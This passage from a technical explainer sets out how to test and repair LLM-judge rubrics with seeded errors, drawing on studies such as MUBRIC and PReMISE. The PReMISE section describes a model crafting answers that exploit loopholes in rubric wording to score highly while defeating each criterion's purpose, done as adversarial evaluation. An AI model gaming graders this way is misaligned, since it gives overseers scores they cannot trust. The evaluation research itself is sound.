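The study of class diagrams came close to such a check. It found a correlation of 0.624 between mutation score and precision on unaltered diagrams, but precision does not measure how many real defects a judge misses.

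Evaluators can run the seeding procedure in reverse for their own suite. An expert finds a real error in a model's answer and corrects only that error. The original answer then serves as the mutant and the corrected one as the base output, so the evaluator can calculate paired discrimination as usual. Just and colleagues did much the same with code when they isolated each bug fix.

The experts should choose answers at random and not see the grader's verdicts. If they start from answers that the grader has flagged, they will find mostly errors that it can detect. They will also overlook some errors themselves, so even a careful sample will over-represent the errors that people notice.

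The main obstacle is the amount of reading. If 2 per cent of answers contain a near-miss error, the experts have to read about 3,000 answers to collect 60 errors. That is often too much to repeat for every new version of a rubric, but one such sample would show whether the seeded errors are much easier or harder to catch than the real ones.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Estimating how many errors remain was the original purpose of fault seeding, a method usually credited to Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM. Suppose someone plants 50 errors in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 40 of them along with 24 real ones. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, then

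planted errors found ÷ all planted errors = real errors found ÷ all real errors

and so

all real errors = 24 × 50 ÷ 40 = 30

The testers have found 24, so six remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by tagging some and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a later catch.

Chance alone makes the figure uncertain. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 40 out of 50 runs from 67 to 89 per cent, which gives 27 to 36 real errors in total. The number remaining could be from 3 to 12, and this range does not account for chance in how many real errors the testers found.

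A worse problem arises if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. In every row of this table, the testers find 40 of the 50 planted errors and 24 real ones:

| Share of real errors that testers find | Real errors in all | Actually remaining | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 6 |
| 20% | 120 | 96 | 6 |

The estimate is the same in every row because the formula uses only the three numbers the testers know, and those don't change. Planting 500 errors instead of 50 would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate just as wrong. If planted errors are harder to catch than real ones, as in the seven small programs Andrews and colleagues studied, the formula overestimates the number of real errors.

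Blind spots in the rubric cause the same failure. Suppose a set of answers has 50 errors, 30 of kinds the rubric covers and 20 of kinds it doesn't. The grader finds 24 of the 30 and none of the 20. If the evaluator planted only errors of the covered kinds, the estimate is again 30 instead of 50.

When a grader does the searching, its false alarms can also distort the estimate. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 650 of 10,000 answers, but only 200 of the 10,000 contained an error. Dividing 650 by the judge's sensitivity of 80 per cent would give 813 faulty answers, about four times the actual number. The formula for the true error rate given earlier subtracts the false alarms first, but it is correct only if the judge is as sensitive to real errors as to seeded ones. If the judge catches only 40 per cent of real errors, it flags 5.7 per cent of the answers, and the formula gives an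 error rate of 0.9 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

Having experts read a random sample of the answers a grader passed is a safer way to estimate how many errors it missed. If they find errors in six of 300 answers, then about 2 per cent of the passed answers contain an error that an expert can find, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. This estimate doesn't depend on how closely seeded errors resemble real ones.

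## Repairing the suite and testing it again

Each missed mutant reveals a fixable weakness in a suite, even if the mutation score doesn't predict how many real errors the suite will catch. The difficulty is fixing the weakness without making the grader reject good answers, and then confirming that the fix works on errors other than those that prompted it.

### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

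| Why the suite missed the error | Repair | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion covers it | Add one, with the correct fact if possible | Good answers that don't meet the new requirement lose marks |
| The judge misapplies a criterion | Reword it to say exactly what to check | Narrow wording can reject other valid answers |
| The penalty is too small | Raise the weight, or cap the total mark | Existing false alarms on that item cost more |
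| The grader can't see the error | Show it more evidence | Often falls, as it did for the clinical agents |
| The judge overlooks details in a long answer | Split the judgement into separate checks | One wrong verdict among many can fail a good answer |
| The judge can't do the check reliably | Add code, a search or a second judge | The false alarms of both graders add up |

Heavier penalties need care, as the electric-car rubric shows. To bring the answer with the wrong range below the pass mark of 80, the rubric would have to make calculation worth more than 40 points instead of 20. It would be simpler to cap the score of any answer with a wrong figure, for example at 70. But if the judge wrongly objected to "about 270 km", the cap would fail a correct answer that would otherwise have lost only a few points.

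New criteria can also penalise good answers. If an evaluator adds ten yes/no items and the judge wrongly fails 1 per cent of good answers on each, up to 10 per cent of good answers will lose a mark. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that alternately adds and prunes criteria. Two rounds improved agreement with expert-written rubrics by 17.6 per cent over the draft rubrics, but the final rubrics were 19 to 82 per cent longer, depending on the benchmark.

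Rubrics can also become too strict. *C2* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that separate better answers from worse ones. In a blind review of 80 rubrics from before training and 80 from after, the share with no faults rose from 35 to 52.5 per cent. The number that were over-constrained also rose, from 10 to 15, though this difference could be due to chance.

A model that edits rubrics needs information about how the grading went wrong. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which derives criteria from experts' comments, gives the editing model the judge's reasoning and the current criteria as well as the score. The model can then distinguish a missing criterion from one that is too broad, redundant or unclear about when it applies.

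### How MUBRIC repairs a rubric

Yang and colleagues automated the whole cycle in MUBRIC. They first collected 1,000 tasks, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A language model listed what was wrong with each rejected response, then grouped the defects by how an editor could reproduce them and which quality they would damage. This produced 201 mutation operators. In one, for example, a model takes an answer that shows its reasoning and makes one step invalid but keeps the final answer.

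For each new task, MUBRIC then works as follows:

1. The judge model writes a rubric from the task description alone, and another model writes a reference answer.
2. A model selects suitable operators and applies each one to a separate copy of the reference answer. A verifier discards any copy that is not really worse.
3. The judge scores the reference answer and the mutants, one rubric item at a time. It regrades apparent misses three times and takes the majority result.
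4. A model revises the rubric to cover the errors that the judge still missed. It can add a criterion, clarify one or change a weight, but it must state a general requirement for the task.
5. The judge applies the new rubric to the same mutants. MUBRIC keeps the revision only if it penalises them more effectively.

The thresholds in the detection rule described earlier, 8 points in total or 2 on one item, mattered little. In one test of seven threshold combinations, six gave the same final accuracy and the strictest lowered it by less than a percentage point. But MUBRIC regrades only apparent misses, so if a mark falls by chance, the error counts as detected and the gap in the rubric remains.

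The false claim that toasting removes all the oil from sesame seeds had not lowered the tahini recipe's score of 100. MUBRIC added an eighth item that forbids false or misleading claims about ingredients and methods. The altered recipe then scored 1 out of 4 on this item and 87.5 overall, while the original still scored 100. The judge also took a mark off under a revised item about quantities, although the seeded error had not changed any quantity. This deduction looks like a mistake, but it contributed to the lower score that made the repair appear successful.

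To catch the error in the word-count answer, the suite needed only a clearer criterion. The old item ruled out "major calculation errors", and the new one requires every intermediate calculation to be correct. The judge's mark on that item fell from 4 to 0, and the total fell from 100 to 82.35. In a third example, a web form returned the user to an empty form instead of showing the results. Rewording one item lowered that answer's score from 100 to 88.46. All three answers would still pass if the pass mark were 80, so a suite that reports only passes and failures would also need a heavier penalty.

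### What MUBRIC's accuracy figures mean

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on 703 tasks that they had not used to build the operators. Each task had a better and a worse response, and a rubric was right if it gave the better one the higher score. With results from two judge models combined, MUBRIC was right 57.27 per cent of the time. The best of six rival methods, MRRG, combines criteria from several simulated evaluators and was right 49.78 per cent of the time.

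Every rival to MUBRIC scored below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, and one scored only 34 per cent. Ties are the likely reason. A rubric gets credit only when the better response scores higher, so a tie presumably counts as wrong, although the paper doesn't discuss ties. Counting ties this way could change which rubric comes out ahead. Suppose rubric A ranks 45 per cent of pairs correctly, ties 30 per cent and gets 25 per cent wrong, while rubric B ranks 55 per cent correctly, ties 5 per cent and gets 40 per cent wrong. B is more accurate if ties count as wrong, but if each tie counted as half, A would lead by 60 to 57.5. MUBRIC is designed to create differences in score, so some of its advantage may come from breaking ties.

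MUBRIC's lead over MRRG is also uneven. About 60 per cent of it comes from one set of 129 chat tasks, which makes up 18 per cent of the tests. On that set, MRRG scored 31 per cent with one judge and 26 per cent with the other, which again suggests many ties.

An experiment with only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge helps to show which parts of the method matter:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
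| MUBRIC with operators from real defects | 51.78% |
| Initial rubric, unrevised | 47.94% |
| Revised once without seeing any missed errors | 45.38% |
| MUBRIC with operators that a model invented for each task | 44.24% |

Asking a model to improve the rubric without guidance made it slightly worse, and so did testing it on invented errors. Testing it on errors drawn from real responses improved it by 3.84 points, or about 27 of the 703 tasks. MUBRIC used the larger GPT-5.4 for its extra steps, but that alone can't explain the gain, because the unguided revision used the same model. But the unrevised rubric already beat MRRG by about 2.6 points with this judge, so mutation testing accounts for only part of MUBRIC's lead over other methods.

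The study shows that the revised rubrics ranked more real pairs correctly. It reports no control edits, so it does not show how often the rubrics penalise a harmless change.

### Splitting one judgement into many

A new criterion doesn't help much when the judge can't apply it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools.

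The main test used 495 pairs of notes. In 293 pairs, the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. Removing a fact was difficult because notes often repeat important information. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks.

Fox and colleagues' main measure, which they call paired discrimination, is the paired AUROC defined earlier. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. An omission, unlike a false statement, gives the judge no text to compare with the transcript.

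Changing the question or asking it repeatedly mostly made the judge stricter, as the first three rows show:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also ask whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Ask both eight times and combine the answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, check each one, flag the note if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
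| Do the listing and checking in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| List and check, but flag less important omissions too | 59.0% | 35.7% |

One change of wording, instructing Composo's own judge to report omissions, raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 per cent without increasing false alarms, although the judge was already flagging 12.1 per cent of complete notes.

Listing the facts worked better. One model reads only the transcript and writes down about 39 facts, another removes weak ones and grades the rest by importance, and the judge then marks each fact as present or absent. On a held-out set, the judge's AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when it had the list but still gave one overall score, and to 0.786 when it gave separate verdicts on a similar list. The list alone therefore provided about a third of the improvement.

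The scoring rule also affected how many omissions the suite caught. Averaging the verdicts gave complete notes a score of 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. The scores were close because one missing fact hardly affects an average of 38 verdicts. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent, flagging notes whose average fell below a threshold caught 7.6 per cent of the omissions, while flagging notes with any critical fact marked absent caught 20.6 per cent.

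An automatic prompt optimiser produced the single-request version, which worked only when the judge was allowed to reason at length. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but it didn't identify the missing fact.

Neither method can fully replace an ordinary judge. The separate steps scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, since an invented statement doesn't remove any listed fact. They would need a second judge to check for false statements. If they were paired with Composo's own judge, which has a false-alarm rate of 12.1 per cent, the two together could flag up to 14.8 per cent of complete notes. When the note repeated the missing fact under another heading, the separate steps caught none of 57 cases and the single request caught four.

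The test may favour judges that list facts from transcripts, because the researchers built it the same way. They respond that a simple fact-checking recipe with different prompts ranked omissions just as well, with an AUROC of 0.817, although its own rule flagged 98.7 per cent of complete notes. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The doctor, who was one of the authors but did not know which method had given which verdict, sided with the separate steps every time.

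### The same methods on notes from real products

Fox and colleagues then ran the judges on 261 notes from three commercial products. The consultations were simulated, but nobody had planted the errors. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

The separate steps flagged 51.7 per cent of the notes with an omission and 22.4 per cent of the others. The single request flagged 85.1 and 44.2 per cent respectively. Both methods caught more omissions than in the main test, but their false-alarm rates rose at least sevenfold. The notes in the main test had at most one planted omission, whereas real notes have many small ones. The separate steps found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 per note in the main test.

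Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. Even so, the thresholds clearly did not carry over. With a lower threshold, the single request flagged 32.2 per cent of notes with an omission and 5.2 per cent of the others, compared with 29.9 and 9.8 per cent for the best ordinary judge. The single request's result is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose its threshold on the same notes they used to test it.

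An evaluator should therefore set the threshold on real outputs from the system under test, then check it on other outputs from that system. With the single request, the three products' false-alarm rates ranged from 30 to 71 per cent before the adjustment, so one threshold may not suit them all.

### Editing a rubric that many questions share

A flaw in a shared rubric affects every question that uses it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits such rubrics by checking whether the criteria are clear, whether judges agree when using them, whether the scores match people's preferences, and whether loopholes in the wording let a bad answer score highly.

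For the last check, a model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. An answer counts as an exploit if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirms that it defeats the criterion's purpose. These answers resemble mutants written to beat the rubric, so the results don't show how often ordinary answers would beat it.

Roy and colleagues tried two repairs. One dropped criteria that didn't reliably favour the answers people preferred. A criterion about length, for instance, may distinguish many pairs but favour the preferred answer only half the time. Dropping such criteria raised agreement with human preferences from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent. However, judges did about as well with no rubric, so the repair mostly removed the harm that the original criteria had done. The averages were 68.7 per cent with no rubric and 68.5 per cent with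 the repaired one, excluding one combination in which the judge often refused to answer without a rubric.

The other repair changed the wording of the criteria, using seven types of edit. For example, an editor could cap the score of any answer with a false claim, split a criterion that combined helpfulness with accuracy, specify that headings alone earn no credit, or prevent good marks elsewhere from compensating for a wrong answer. To limit side effects, the researchers kept each criterion to 150 words or fewer and accepted an edit only after testing it on separate samples.

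The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Agreement between judges and the match with human preferences barely changed, with agreement going from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Accepting edits regardless of their effect on agreement reduced successful attacks to 29.9 per cent, but agreement fell to 0.488. The attack figures are probably somewhat high, since people judged 6 of 22 supposed exploits in a sample to be good answers.

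### Overfitting to the seeded errors

A repair overfits when it improves results on the errors used to design it but not on similar new ones. Suppose an evaluator tells a judge to check that every charging stop includes a reserve. The judge will catch more mutants of the electric-car answer, but it may still pass a loan calculation that leaves out the fees. A judge told to check that each total includes every required amount is more likely to catch both omissions.

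Even a general instruction can seem to work by chance. Suppose a judge always detects 10 of 40 mutants, always misses another 10 and detects each of the remaining 20 half the time, so that it detects 20 on average. If the evaluator tries ten new wordings that make no difference and keeps the best result, that result will average about 23 detections. The detection rate will appear to have risen from 50 to 58 per cent.

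A gain on the examples used to choose a prompt may not carry over to new ones. Fox and colleagues used an optimiser to rewrite the prompt that checks each fact, with 45 consultations for learning, 20 for choosing the best version and 47 for a final test. The chosen prompt gained 5.2 points of AUROC on the 20 consultations but scored 2.3 points below the original in the final test. The earlier gain was not statistically significant, as the new prompt did better in 8 comparisons and worse in 3.

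MUBRIC carries the same risk, because it accepts revisions after retesting them on the same mutants that prompted them. Requiring general criteria offers some protection, and the 703 pairs of real responses provide a separate test of the method. An evaluator who repairs a single suite also needs a separate test.

### A plan for the retest

The evaluator should set the test material aside before starting any repairs:

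1. **Divide the questions into three sets.** Use one to design repairs, one to choose between them and one for the final test. Keep all the mutants of a question in the same set.
2. **Hold back some error types.** If the repair set contains wrong doses, for example, save wrong blood-pressure targets for the final test. This shows whether a repair helps with related errors.
3. **Collect fresh base outputs.** Include answers from models that did not supply the original ones, and have a different model or person write some of the errors.
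4. **Write control edits for each repair.** They should resemble the errors that the repair targets.
5. **Add natural errors.** Even a small sample can show whether the repair works outside the seeded set.

The old and new versions of the suite should then grade the same material. These are invented results for one repair:

| Outputs flagged | Old suite | Repaired suite |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants used to design the repair | 40% | 85% |
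| New mutants of the same types | 42% | 65% |
| Mutants of related types held back | 45% | 46% |
| Fresh base outputs | 4% | 6% |
| Control edits | 5% | 14% |

Detection rose by 45 points on the original mutants but by only 23 on new ones, so about half of the apparent gain was overfitting. The repair did not improve detection of related errors. It also made the judge much more likely to flag harmless edits, a problem that barely showed up on the unedited base outputs. The evaluator should revise the new criterion before adopting it.

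The test has to be large enough to support such conclusions. The earlier formula for comparing two judges on the same mutants also works for comparing the old and repaired suites. To show that the false-alarm rate is probably no higher than 5 per cent, the evaluator needs at least 73 good outputs if the suite flags none of them, and more if it flags any.

A stopping rule written in advance keeps the evaluator from adjusting the suite indefinitely. For example, the evaluator might stop when two successive repairs each add less than 3 points of paired discrimination on the second set, or when any further gain would push false alarms above 5 per cent. The evaluator uses the final set only once, after finishing the repairs. If the suite does badly on it and the evaluator makes more changes, the next final test needs new questions.

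The evaluator should publish a list of the mutants that the finished suite still misses. The evaluator also has to regrade earlier models' answers with the repaired suite, because otherwise a new model could look worse than an old one only because it was graded more strictly.
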